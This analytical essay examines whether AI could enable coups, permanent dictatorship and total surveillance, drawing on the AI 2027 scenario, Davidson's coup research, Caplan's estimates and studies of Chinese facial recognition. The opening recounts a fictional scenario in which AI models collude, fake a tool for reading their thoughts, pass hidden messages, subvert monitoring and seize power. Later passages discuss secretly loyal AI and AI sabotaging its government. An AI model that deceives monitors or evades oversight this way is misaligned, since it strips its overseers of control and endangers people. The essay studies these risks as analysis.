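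In the race ending, the committee votes to continue, and in November 2027 Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5, but the weaker ones can't keep up, and Agent-4 colludes with it. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading its thoughts, which wrongly reports that they are harmless.

In the AI 2027 scenario, senior officials talk to an AI called Agent-5 for hours a day from December 2027. Within a few months it knows "everything of consequence" happening in the US government and OpenBrain, the fictional company that built it. Because officials consult it about their work, it doesn't need to bug them. Copies that handle classified material also have hidden ways to pass secrets to other copies.

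By mid-2028 Agent-5 has completely subverted the monitoring system, and the committee no longer has real control. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Drones hunt down the survivors. In this ending, AI takes over by advising powerful people, and any surveillance of ordinary citizens plays no visible part.

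In the slowdown ending, the committee votes to slow down. Researchers collect lies that Agent-4 told and use them to train a lie detector for AI. Earlier detectors had raised so many false alarms that companies ignored them. The researchers also question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its research, and the copies contradict one another. The company then shuts Agent-4 down.

In November 2027 the government merges the leading American projects. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, and some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. Two measures make a secret plot harder. The new models reason in English, so a hidden loyalty would be easier to notice. Committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can also read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models, except consumer data.

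Monitoring a small group protects an election in March 2028, when the log rule prevents anyone on the committee from secretly getting campaign advice from the strongest model. After an argument, the members give both major parties equal access, partly because somebody might otherwise go to the press.

Lie detectors for humans come up in July 2028, during negotiations between the United States and China. A footnote discusses whether American officials could use one to prove that they were telling the truth. China wouldn't trust a detector built by American AI, and its own AI might sabotage a Chinese one. An appendix adds that politicians don't want lie detection to spread because it would make lying harder for them.

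In the story's more hopeful ending, the US government has a "superintelligent surveillance system which some would call dystopian" by 2029. It "mostly limits itself to fighting real crime", and the AI's skill at public relations smooths over much of the possible dissent. The story doesn't describe how the system works or which rules restrain it. According to an appendix, the committee of ten to twenty people that controls AI will eventually have to give up its power or use AI to end democracy, and both outcomes are plausible. That committee may therefore decide what the surveillance system is for.

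In the scenario, pro-democracy protests break out in China around 2030. The government tries to suppress them, but its own AI, which had secretly made a deal with its American counterpart two years earlier, sabotages the effort and helps to organise a bloodless coup. A ruler who replaces unreliable police with AI still depends on the AI's loyalty, which may be harder to judge than a police chief's.

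### How likely a coup is

Davidson and colleagues don't give an overall probability or say how many powerful people would try to seize control. Davidson is more specific in an interview, Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which puts the probability at 10 percent over the next 30 years. The introduction to another interview with him, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), says the danger may be comparable to that of AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend.

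A 10 percent chance over 30 years, spread evenly, is about one in 285 each year. In practice, most of the risk would come after AI surpassed human experts, so a few years without a coup before then would be little evidence against the estimate. The estimate is also high compared with Caplan's 5 percent chance of perpetual world totalitarianism within a thousand years. If half of these coups led to such a regime, they alone would create a 5 percent chance of it within the first 30 years.

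The appendix on power grabs in *AI 2027* calls one "far from inevitable" but gives no probability. Any estimate has to combine guesses about how capable AI becomes, who controls it and whether whoever controls it wants to rule, so Davidson's 10 percent is best read as a sign of how seriously he takes the danger.

### What might prevent one

**Rival AI companies.** If several companies had equally good AI, each could help expose or resist another's plot. Davidson and colleagues agree that a coup would be much more likely with only one project, but think the risk would still be serious with a few. They expect the number of leading projects to fall, though they acknowledge evidence against this. In one dataset of the most expensive models, only four groups appear between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty after that. Rivals might also steal a leading model or reproduce it cheaply.

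Their reply depends on how much advantage a short lead gives. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates its own research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. If so, a company four months behind could be hopelessly outmatched. If progress stayed closer to its earlier pace, a lead of a few months would be useful, but probably not enough for a company to overpower a state.

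Armed forces usually buy equipment slowly and test it for years. Davidson and colleagues accept that militaries will be cautious, but expect competition between countries to weaken this caution, especially if AI starts improving weapons very quickly. A coup might also need only a small automated force, as the examples from Dahomey and Ghana suggest.

Those examples offer weaker support than they seem. Soldiers who stood aside for fellow soldiers might fight robots controlled by a company executive. A small robot force would have to be strong enough to win, or the plotters would have to convince the rest of the army that it had already won. Slow adoption would therefore make the Reeves scenario much less likely, but it would do little to stop an elected leader from gradually using AI in the civil service and the courts.

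One of the report's main recommendations is that companies train AI to follow the law, refuse unlawful orders, and refuse to help anyone give an AI system a secret loyalty. The appendix to *AI 2027* similarly argues that if engineers can make AI loyal to a person, they can very likely make it loyal to the rule of law. Military AI could stay out of a real constitutional crisis.

But AI may know less about the situation than a human officer, and a leader could feed it false information or search for a legal argument that it would accept. Some steps towards a coup might also be legal, including giving an AI a secret loyalty. If an AI had such a loyalty, its refusals during testing would not be evidence that it would refuse during a real coup.

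A rule against unlawful orders would also do little to prevent lawful surveillance. If Amodei is right that recording every public conversation would probably be constitutional, an AI trained to obey the law might make those recordings but refuse to surround the White House. Davidson and colleagues also propose that government AI must not serve partisan interests, which would close part of this gap. Someone would still have to decide whether an investigation was partisan, and the leader who ordered it would deny it.

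Their other proposals for governments are meant to keep any one person from controlling too much AI. Armed forces would buy AI from several independent suppliers, and no individual would command enough of it to stage a coup. Governments would merge AI projects only if necessary to reduce other risks. Legislatures would hire enough technical staff to understand what the leading companies were doing.

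A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a president acting alone couldn't change a supplier's terms of service, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also suspect that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would seize power if it became easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling obstacles. That argument is plausible for an executive who happens to gain control of a powerful model, but less reassuring about an elected leader who is already weakening the courts.

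Several of the report's safeguards against coups involve surveillance of the people who control AI. Companies would log how people use powerful models and look across the logs for signs of a plot, since a single request may look innocent. This could conflict with Plan A's rule against keeping consumer data, unless companies logged only the use of their most powerful internal models. In *AI 2027*, that would mean monitoring the work of about 250 people. But a chief executive could demand unmonitored access, perhaps by claiming that it would speed up work or reduce legal risk, so the report calls for security that binds even the most senior executives.

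## Permanent dictatorship, and whether watching people controls them

Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of an AI-enabled coup could stay in power indefinitely, which no totalitarian government has yet managed. 80,000 Hours calls a regime "totalitarian" if it forces the whole population into complete subservience to the state, and calls such a regime "stable" if it lasts for centuries or millennia. The Nazis ruled for twelve years. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people but held power for only four years. The Soviet Communist Party ruled from 1917 to 1991, and North Korea's Kim family has ruled since 1948.

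A ruler can stay in power without being totalitarian. According to the abstract of Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat*, the brutal governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians, but needed only a small fraction of that brutality to keep power. The main purpose of the brutality was to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers. A dictator who only wants to rule for life might therefore need much less surveillance than one who wants to change what everybody thinks.

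### How totalitarian regimes have ended

Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. In the Soviet Union and China, the worst repression ended when a ruler died. Stalin's successors killed far fewer people than he had, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet system and tried to reform it, and it collapsed within a few years. In 1989, East Germans brought down their government with mass protests.

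In chapter excerpts posted on Bet On It as *What the Future Holds*, Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. He thinks a regime must solve the problem of succession to last, and that the example of freer countries makes this difficult. A regime that shuts its future leaders off from the outside world may fall dangerously behind its rivals, but if it lets them see how those rivals live, they may stop believing in the system they are about to inherit. A world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals.

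Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate is often described less precisely as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism. The chapter, which 80,000 Hours quotes, also gives estimates that depend on how the world changes.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
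| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

None of these conditions concerns surveillance. The political ones matter most, since the risk is 250 times higher with a single country than with today's number. But much of that gap follows from the definition, because a world government can hardly exist alongside two hundred independent countries. The 25 percent figure is more informative, because it is Caplan's estimate of the chance of a millennium of totalitarian rule if the world did unite.

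This is a problem for Bostrom, who pairs universal monitoring with stronger global governance. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that "unification itself is the greater threat". He added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

Stephen Clare's 2024 profile for 80,000 Hours puts the chance of permanent dictatorship arising in roughly the next century at about 0.3 percent. The older profile gave no probability of its own. Clare multiplies three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries it, and a 5 percent chance that they succeed. Caplan's estimate, spread evenly over a thousand years, comes to 0.5 percent a century, so the two estimates are closer than they first appear.

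Clare's last guess is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. But a dictator who wanted to keep only one large country would face less resistance, and Clare thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Such a dictator might not need a coup, since Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, counts almost 6 billion people already living in countries without free and fair elections. If the chance of success were 50 percent instead of 5, the total risk would be about 3 percent.

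Davidson's estimate of a 10 percent chance of an AI-enabled coup within 30 years is also hard to reconcile with Clare's first two guesses, which imply only about a 6 percent chance that anyone tries to make their rule permanent in the next century. Most people who seized a country with AI would presumably want to keep it, so at least one of these estimates is probably badly wrong.

In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted by 80,000 Hours, Ord judges a regime by whether humanity could still achieve a good future once the regime ended. If so, he calls it a "dark age", however long it lasted. A regime doesn't have to last forever to be an existential catastrophe, because he also counts one that survives until some outside force destroys humanity. He thinks Hitler and Stalin showed that a state can become an imperial superpower while keeping extreme control over its people, though he doubts that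 either had the means to make his rule last.

### What surveillance could and couldn't fix

Surveillance would help a ruler against some of the things that have ended past regimes, but it would do little about others.

| What has ended regimes | What watching citizens could do | What else a ruler would need |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt | Expose organisers early | Police, soldiers or robots that obey |
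| Reform from within | Expose disloyal subordinates, but not stop a leader who changes course | A way to keep the leadership's aims fixed |
| Succession | Help to choose a loyal heir, but not keep the heir loyal | A much longer life, or an AI that can take over |
| Outside example | Catch people who read or share foreign news | A world without freer countries, or no need to learn from them |
| Defeat in war | Very little | Military superiority |

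Succession is the hardest of these problems to solve by watching people, because whoever inherits power also inherits control of the surveillance. 80,000 Hours suggests that better lie detection could help a regime hire only true believers. A dying dictator could use it to test his heir, but the test would reveal only what the heir believed that day. After ten years in charge, the heir might have changed his mind, and there would be nobody above him to order another test.

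An AI successor could solve this problem in principle. The most extensive discussion of the idea, according to 80,000 Hours, is *AGI and Lock-In*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. The report argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

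A dictator would give an AI his goals and control of the army, the surveillance system and the country's cyber defences. The AI would keep many copies of itself, and error-correcting software would compare them and repair any that had changed. When the hardware wore out, the AI would move to new machines, so it would never die or need an heir. It would use surveillance to find anyone who might become strong enough to threaten it.

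Error correction keeps the AI's code the same, but the world would still change. An instruction to protect the ruling party wouldn't specify which side the AI should back if the party split. A regime could partly solve this by keeping an early copy of the AI and asking it to rule on each new dispute. That works only if the early copy had the right goals. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese government discovers too late that its AI never had the right goals.

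People who take lock-in seriously also disagree about how strong the case is that it is possible. Holden Karnofsky argued that advanced AI could produce societies that stay the same for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he later called this one of the weakest points in his case and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". A later summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions and the first immortal beings among developments that could fix the course of the future. Its author thinks such developments are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes, but isn't very confident that they will happen.

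The case for permanent dictatorship therefore depends mainly on AI that can govern and fight. Surveillance helps most against revolt, and even there only if a ruler can learn what he needs to know by watching people.

### The dictator's information problem

In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI could give dictatorships an advantage they lacked in the twentieth century. The Center for Humane Technology's *Flock is Just the Beginning* summarises a talk in which he said that older technology made centralising power too difficult and costly, and that AI might reverse this. A central planner in Moscow could never process everything that happened in the Soviet economy, but a future planner with enough data and machine learning might be able to, and might also be able to work out what people wanted and manipulate them.

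Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could make dictators more deluded. The political scientist Henry Farrell restated the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He explained that officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and a model trained on those figures learns the falsehoods. Machine learning can also confirm its own mistakes. If a model sends police to a district because it had many arrests, they will make more arrests there, and the new data will seem to prove the model right. Journalists or opposition politicians may expose the error in a democracy, but few people can safely do so in a dictatorship.

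Farrell admits that the 2022 article made "plausibility claims" and didn't test them. Its argument about officials also applies less well to total surveillance than to ordinary government statistics. A mayor can make up harvest figures more easily than a million camera feeds, though he could still influence which alarms his staff reported to the capital.

A dictator punishes dissent to stop ordinary citizens from organising against him, but he also wants to know how angry they are, because hidden anger can turn a small protest into a revolution. The more he punishes honest opinions, the fewer he hears. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people pretending to support a government they privately dislike. Some dictatorships try to find out what people really think through petition systems and opinion polls that only officials may read.

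Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested whether AI removes this trade-off. According to Farrell, Yang took 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo and scored them with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. In the earlier abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang reports that AI censors less accurately where there has been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy falls further in a crisis, when people start to say things they had kept to themselves. Training it on more censored posts barely helped.

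Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped considerably because they contained the kinds of criticism that Weibo users had learned to avoid. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, therefore warn that data from democracies can make repressive AI more effective. One of Farrell's readers compared this to an old joke in which the Soviets conquer the world but keep Finland capitalist so they know what things should cost.

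Yang's result also complicates Caplan's argument. A world government would have no foreign rivals to demoralise its future leaders, but it would also have no free country whose citizens' speech could be used to train its software to recognise dissent. It could use old data until people's language and complaints changed.

Another of Farrell's readers made the good objection that the Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949 without especially reliable information about public opinion. It has relied on local officials and informants, and on a loyal party and army. A dictator who doesn't know how many people hate him is more likely to get a nasty surprise, but he may still survive it.

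### Can better data get round it?

Yang tested how well AI could censor posts, which is only part of surveillance. Newer language models may also have less of the problem he found, because they are trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it from countries with little censorship. If adding Chinese posts from Twitter improved an older model, the millions of political arguments in this text probably give newer models a similar advantage. But people in China still invent new slang and jokes to avoid censorship, and foreign websites won't always contain them.

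A government could also record people in private, where they speak more honestly, but they will watch what they say if they know about the microphones. Secret recording avoids this problem but deters nobody. Bostrom's freedom tag is not secret, since people would know they were wearing it. A government can switch between secret and open recording, but once it arrests people for remarks they made at dinner, everyone will know that it records private conversations.

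Actions are harder to fake than words. People can praise a president they dislike every day, but they will find it difficult to organise a strike without meeting the other strikers. A government that tracked every meeting might not know who was unhappy, and could be badly wrong about public opinion, but it could still prevent a revolt as long as people couldn't organise without its noticing. This seems to be the best reply to the information problem.

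Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that any system could reliably search a whole population for such people, because it would have the same problem with false alarms as Bostrom's. In their example, a system that is 99 percent accurate scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. It finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

They go too far in concluding that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach" and that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic. If the government gave everyone it had flagged a second test that was also 99 percent accurate, only about 100 innocent people would still be flagged, and a third test would leave about one. This works only if the tests make independent mistakes, and they often wouldn't. Someone who looks suspicious on camera because he walks around at night may look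 suspicious in his phone records for the same reason.

Their stronger argument is that people adapt. Once people learn that the software looks for certain words or journeys, they use other words or leave their phones at home. Total surveillance would make this harder, since leaving a phone at home achieves little if cameras cover the whole route. But Anastasopoulos and Lian also point out that officials and companies have reasons to mislead the government. A police chief may hide alarms to make his district look stable or exaggerate them to look vigilant, and a company selling the software may overstate how well it works.

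### What studies of China have found

The best evidence that surveillance reduces unrest comes from an economics study of facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news data on 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. It identified 7,837 Chinese companies that worked on facial recognition, and 28,023 contracts between these companies and police or other public security bodies. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

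They first asked whether local governments buy the technology because of unrest. Local security agencies bought noticeably more facial recognition in the three months after an episode of unrest, but purchases had risen only slightly before it. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Agencies that had bought more of the technology later hired fewer police officers, and the officers they hired were more likely to have skilled desk jobs.

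It is harder to tell whether the purchases then reduced unrest. Places with more unrest buy more surveillance, so a simple comparison could make it look as though cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't control. They used 18 measures, including temperature, rain and wind, to identify times when unrest was more likely, and compared places that had already bought different amounts of facial recognition.

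The same kind of weather led to less unrest in places with more of the technology. AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect how wealthy or modern a place was. Past local unrest didn't explain the result either.

This is good evidence that facial recognition helped, but other explanations are possible. A district that bought many cameras may also have strengthened its informant networks, which the comparison with hospitals and schools wouldn't reveal. The data on unrest also come from news reports, so they leave out unreported protests. Beraja and colleagues think this matters little, because Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also warn against concluding that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

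The study also found that two years after a company won its first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, it was producing about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Its chance of starting to export roughly tripled. Repression seems to have helped Chinese companies in this industry keep up with their rivals, whereas Caplan expects closed regimes to fall behind. But China was trading with the rest of the world and learning from foreign scientists at the time, which a sealed-off state couldn't do.

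Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compares changes in Chinese counties that had introduced digital surveillance systems with changes in counties that hadn't yet done so. After introducing the systems, local governments spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who can't identify his most determined opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, for instance with better services. Once he can identify them, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

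Xu's and Yang's findings can both be true because they concern different people. Xu's concern activists, who do things that surveillance can detect, such as contacting one another and planning protests. Yang's concern the much larger number of people who keep their opinions to themselves. A government can get better at catching activists without learning what everyone else thinks, and if it then cuts public services, it may give those people more reason to be angry.

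Later evidence gives less support to the idea that surveillance works. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that public dissent in China has continued to rise, based on the China Dissent Monitor's count of incidents. People still protest over unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution. The paper suggests that surveillance and censorship may even make matters worse by reducing trust in the government.

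A rise in protests doesn't show that surveillance has failed. If twice as many people had reason to protest and surveillance prevented 30 percent of the protests that would otherwise happen, the total would still rise by 40 percent. The weather comparison is meant to estimate how many protests surveillance prevented, which a simple count can't do. A strike over wages also isn't necessarily a threat to the government. Many Chinese officials would probably accept more of these strikes if they could be sure that strikers in different cities would never join forces.

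In 2022 they did face a nationwide movement. During the pandemic, everyone in China had a health code on their phone, usually green, yellow or red, that could determine whether they were allowed to travel. That summer, customers of several rural banks in Henan province wanted to protest because they couldn't withdraw their savings. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that local officials turned the customers' codes red to stop them from travelling. This was easy because the officials already knew whom they wanted to stop.

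In November, crowds in several cities protested against lockdowns, many of them holding up blank sheets of paper. The government had no list of participants beforehand, and its surveillance didn't prevent the protests. On 7 December, the government lifted most of the restrictions, but it made no concessions on political freedom and detained some of the people who had taken part.

Iran's government came much closer to losing control. After protests began in 2022 over the law requiring women to cover their hair, the government installed cameras with AI to catch women who disobeyed, but many continued to disobey. In January 2026, millions of people in all 31 provinces joined the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

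Iran's government fell short of total surveillance in coverage and interpretation but made up for it with a brutal response. East Germany, by contrast, had one of the best-informed secret police forces in the world, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, the security forces let them pass, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

### From a partly watched society to a fully watched one

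No fully watched society exists to study. The Chinese studies compare places with more surveillance to places with less, all within one country under one ruling party. They can show that buying more cameras reduced unrest somewhat in the 2010s. Extrapolating from that effect to total surveillance would be a mistake, and it isn't clear whether the resulting estimate would be too high or too low.

The estimate could be too low because people in a partly watched society can still organise where they aren't watched. If the police watch the main square, protesters can plan in a private flat or a neighbouring town. Closing the last few gaps in surveillance could therefore have a much larger effect than closing the first few. The data in *AI-tocracy* also end in 2020, before language models could read messages and describe camera footage. These models could help reveal what people are planning,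 which facial recognition can't do by identifying them in a crowd.

It could also be too high, because some of the effect of surveillance comes from people overestimating it. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff". If people in a city with a few hundred cameras already behave as though the police see everything, adding ten thousand more will change their behaviour less than the first few hundred did. The bluff also fails once people see the system make obvious mistakes. A fully watched society could do without the bluff only if its software worked as well as people feared.

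The number of police may matter more than either of these. A city that faces an occasional protest can send all its officers there and borrow more from its neighbours. If a hundred cities have protests at once, their neighbours have no officers to spare, and knowing every protester's name doesn't help much. *AI-tocracy* found that cities that bought more facial recognition hired fewer officers, which makes this more worrying for a ruler. Robots could remove the shortage, but the ruler would then rely on the AI that controls them as well as on surveillance.

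The Chinese results may also be a poor guide to other countries. Chinese local governments had neighbourhood committees, party officials and community police stations long before they bought facial recognition, so the cameras added to a system that already watched people closely. Carrozza and colleagues think AI may make more difference in countries that are still becoming authoritarian, because it lets governments buy much of what China took decades to build. A government without those committees and local officials would gain more from its first cameras, although it would have fewer people to send when the software detected something.

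## Gradual routes to total surveillance in democracies

A democracy could come close to total surveillance without a coup, a catastrophe or a plan. Officials, companies and households would adopt one system at a time, each for an ordinary reason such as convenience, crime prevention or immigration control. Somebody would later link the systems, and AI would make the combined records searchable.

### How separate systems become one

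A town might buy licence-plate readers to find stolen cars. Because car thieves cross town lines, its police might then share their records with neighbouring police, and eventually with the whole state. Residents might put cameras on their doors because of stolen parcels, and share their location with a weather app. None of them would have meant to build a tracking system, but an official with access to all this data could ask an AI, in ordinary English, who parked near the mosque on Friday and where they went afterwards.

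The United States has already taken some steps towards total surveillance. The Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted in The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, warns that licence-plate readers track drivers across entire states and that AI tools scan millions of social media posts for people of interest.

New sensors increase coverage and continuity, while linking data improves interpretation, because facts that mean little separately can identify someone together. Suppose someone posting anonymously in a city of a million people reveals their neighbourhood (shared by one resident in 50), line of work (one in 20), rough age (one in 10) and dog's breed (one in 100). If these facts are independent, about one person fits all four. Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher giving his own opinions in Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, cites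 work by Lermen and colleagues showing that language models can identify people this way on a large scale.

The number of possible links between surveillance systems grows faster than the number of systems. Ten databases can form 45 pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more. A council voting on the eleventh will usually consider only what it does by itself, so councils rarely vote on the combined system.

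The outcome isn't inevitable, because agencies keep records in incompatible formats and guard them from one another, and voters sometimes object. The scenario is also hard to test because it has no date or threshold, so every new camera can seem to confirm it. A better test is whether democracies ever disconnect linked systems or delete the data they collect.

### Fines without police

*AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, which Schneier and Jon Penney wrote for Schneier on Security in July 2026, describes how linked systems could use cameras and digital tracking to detect every offence, even littering and jaywalking. The system would add the offence to the person's government record, notify and fine them immediately, and alert the authorities and maybe the public. Schneier and Penney compare it to a speed camera that can enforce any rule.

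In the other scenarios, governments have too few people to act on what the software finds. For minor offences, automatic penalties could remove most of that limit, because fines and public shaming don't require a police officer. Schneier and Penney describe how Beijing's cameras recognised Lao Duan, a man blacklisted over unpaid loans, at a major intersection. A large billboard then displayed his face, name and ID number.

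People would still have to review appeals. If each of 340 million Americans broke one petty rule a week, the system would issue about 49 million fines a day. If one person in a hundred appealed and each appeal took half an hour, about 30,000 officials would have to be on duty every day. One reader of the essay commented that human review couldn't keep up, so nobody would have a valid way to challenge a charge. A rich country could afford that many reviewers, but its government might choose not to hire them.

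Schneier and Penney worry most about surveillance's effect on social change. Same-sex relationships and marijuana use were once illegal and widely considered immoral. Many people came to see them as moral while they were still illegal, and the law changed later. That shift in opinion needed a counterculture in which people broke the law and others could see that little harm followed. They argue that if surveillance deters people from breaking the law in this way, social progress becomes "impossible".

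The best reply is that full enforcement might get bad laws repealed sooner, so "impossible" is too strong. Legislators and voters can ignore a silly rule that the police rarely enforce, but not one that costs them money every week. Harsh enforcement can also create a movement, as the 1969 police raid on the Stonewall Inn in New York did.

But this reply is much more convincing for laws against jaywalking than for laws against same-sex relationships. Most voters would never be fined for a same-sex relationship, so they would feel no pressure to change the law, and the people it targeted would find it harder to meet. Several readers predicted that officials would enforce laws selectively, exempting their friends and pursuing their critics over trivial offences. The majority would again have little reason to complain, even about laws that would be intolerable if applied to everyone.

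### A protest the government joins first

In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) imagines how an American administration could stop a protest before it began. Ball, a journalist who worked on the *Guardian*'s coverage of the Snowden leaks, describes a scenario in which the White House sends immigration agents into another city, or federal agents to "observe" polling stations, and residents start to organise.

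In this scenario, federal agencies compare the organisers' public posts with personal data they have bought legally. Someone who once connected an anonymous TikTok account to a shop for a discount may have tied it to their real name and perhaps their home address. The FBI has also spent months running hundreds of AI personas, officially to look for foreign interference. The personas' long posting histories make them seem trustworthy, so organisers let them into private groups on Signal and Telegram. By the time the crowd gathers, the government has read the participants' messages, loaded the organisers' faces into its facial recognition systems and prepared to make mass arrests.

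Encryption doesn't protect a group's messages from a software-run persona that has joined the group. The Stasi had to recruit and meet its informers one at a time, whereas software can copy a persona any number of times. If organisers turned away 95 percent of fake applicants, 60 independent attempts would still give a 95 percent chance that at least one got in. A few friends who meet in person could keep fake members out, but the organisers of a mass protest have to invite strangers.

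Ball says all the technology for this already exists, and only policy and budgets now decide whether it happens. Yet mass arrests also require officers, cells and prosecutors, and the government will eventually have to tell a judge what crime the prisoners committed. Holding a hundred organisers for a week could wreck a march even if the courts then freed them, though news of the arrests might bring out a larger crowd. Ball concludes that peaceful protests like those in Minneapolis would become impossible. China's government has much greater powers but failed to prevent the protests of November 2022, so it is safer to conclude that such protests would become much harder to organise.

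Ball concedes that mass surveillance has so far been "the dog that never barked". London is full of cameras, and life there goes on much as before. When the NSA had to justify its bulk collection after Snowden's leaks, the only result it could point to was the discovery of an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball, like Schneier, attributes this to a shortage of people to read what was collected. Seth Lazar, a philosopher he interviewed, credits our remaining freedom to "the good fortune of incompetence". This is probably only part of the explanation, because courts, journalists and reluctant officials have also restrained governments, and better software doesn't remove them.

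### Letting citizens watch the watchers

The writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that the important choice was who could look through them. He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can view any street camera, and there are cameras inside police headquarters. A person walking home there can check whether someone is waiting around the corner, and an officer making an arrest knows that the neighbours may be watching.

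A reader of Schneier on Security proposed a stricter version, in which anyone who wanted a person's records without a warrant would have to open their own records to that person. People who searched secretly would have their past exposed as well.

Schneier replied to Brin in 2008 that equal access doesn't produce equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identity card, seeing the officer's card in return does little for you, because only the officer can make an arrest. Dwarkesh Patel similarly would like citizens to be able to use AI to check the government as effectively as the government uses it to monitor them. He doubts they will, because AI multiplies whatever power people already have and the government starts with a monopoly on violence. Barak is more hopeful, since AI can expand oversight as well as surveillance.

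Brin's proposal works best where the public can act on what it sees. In 2020 a teenager's phone video of George Floyd's death contradicted the police's first account, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Without an independent court, the video might have achieved nothing. Universal access would also let stalkers and disapproving neighbours watch anyone, which would do little to help the counterculture that Schneier and Penney want to protect.

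A government could instead keep the footage private but log every search and open the log to scrutiny. For many government records, Estonia already lets citizens see which officials have looked at theirs. Such a log would also help with a problem that a reader of Schneier's essay raised, police officers using licence-plate systems to stalk women. It wouldn't prevent abuse by a government willing to falsify the log.

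### The argument that more surveillance would cut crime

Most writers on this subject assume that mass surveillance is bad. In a comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, one reader asked why it is bad. The reader argued that American police solve few crimes and that the country probably has too little surveillance. According to another comment, New York has about 20,000 police cameras, which are useful only for investigating crimes afterwards. AI could direct officers to a robbery in progress and make it worthwhile to pursue petty crime.

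The argument is stronger than its critics usually admit. Crime also restricts people's freedom, particularly in poor districts, and the chance of getting caught seems to deter criminals more than a long sentence does. A city that caught most burglars could give them shorter sentences and still have fewer burglaries.

Even older cameras appear to reduce crime modestly. Eric Piza, Brandon Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of studies in 2019 and found that crime fell by about 13 percent in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was clearest in car parks, and they found no significant reduction in violent crime. Cameras that people actively monitored worked better than those that only recorded, which suggests that AI monitoring might help too.

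Other commenters pointed out that Japan, Taiwan, Finland and Denmark have little crime without mass surveillance. This shows that a country can be safe without it, but the United States could still gain something from it. A better reply is that the argument about crime supports cameras in shops and streets much more than it supports searching people's phones, because reading everyone's texts would do little to catch shoplifters.

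A government could learn who attends which meeting even from cameras limited to public places. One commenter compared accepting such cameras to "picking up pennies in front of a steam roller", since the benefits come every day while the harm might come only once, under a bad government. A city could get many of the benefits and reduce that risk by using AI to detect robberies without identifying passers-by, and by deleting the footage within days. A later government would then inherit no long record, although it could change the rules for new footage.

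### What American law allows

Ball's scenario assumes that agencies can buy data without a warrant. The legal background is the third-party doctrine, which limits the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records (*United States v. Miller*, 1976) or the phone numbers they dial (*Smith v. Maryland*, 1979), because they voluntarily give that information to a company.

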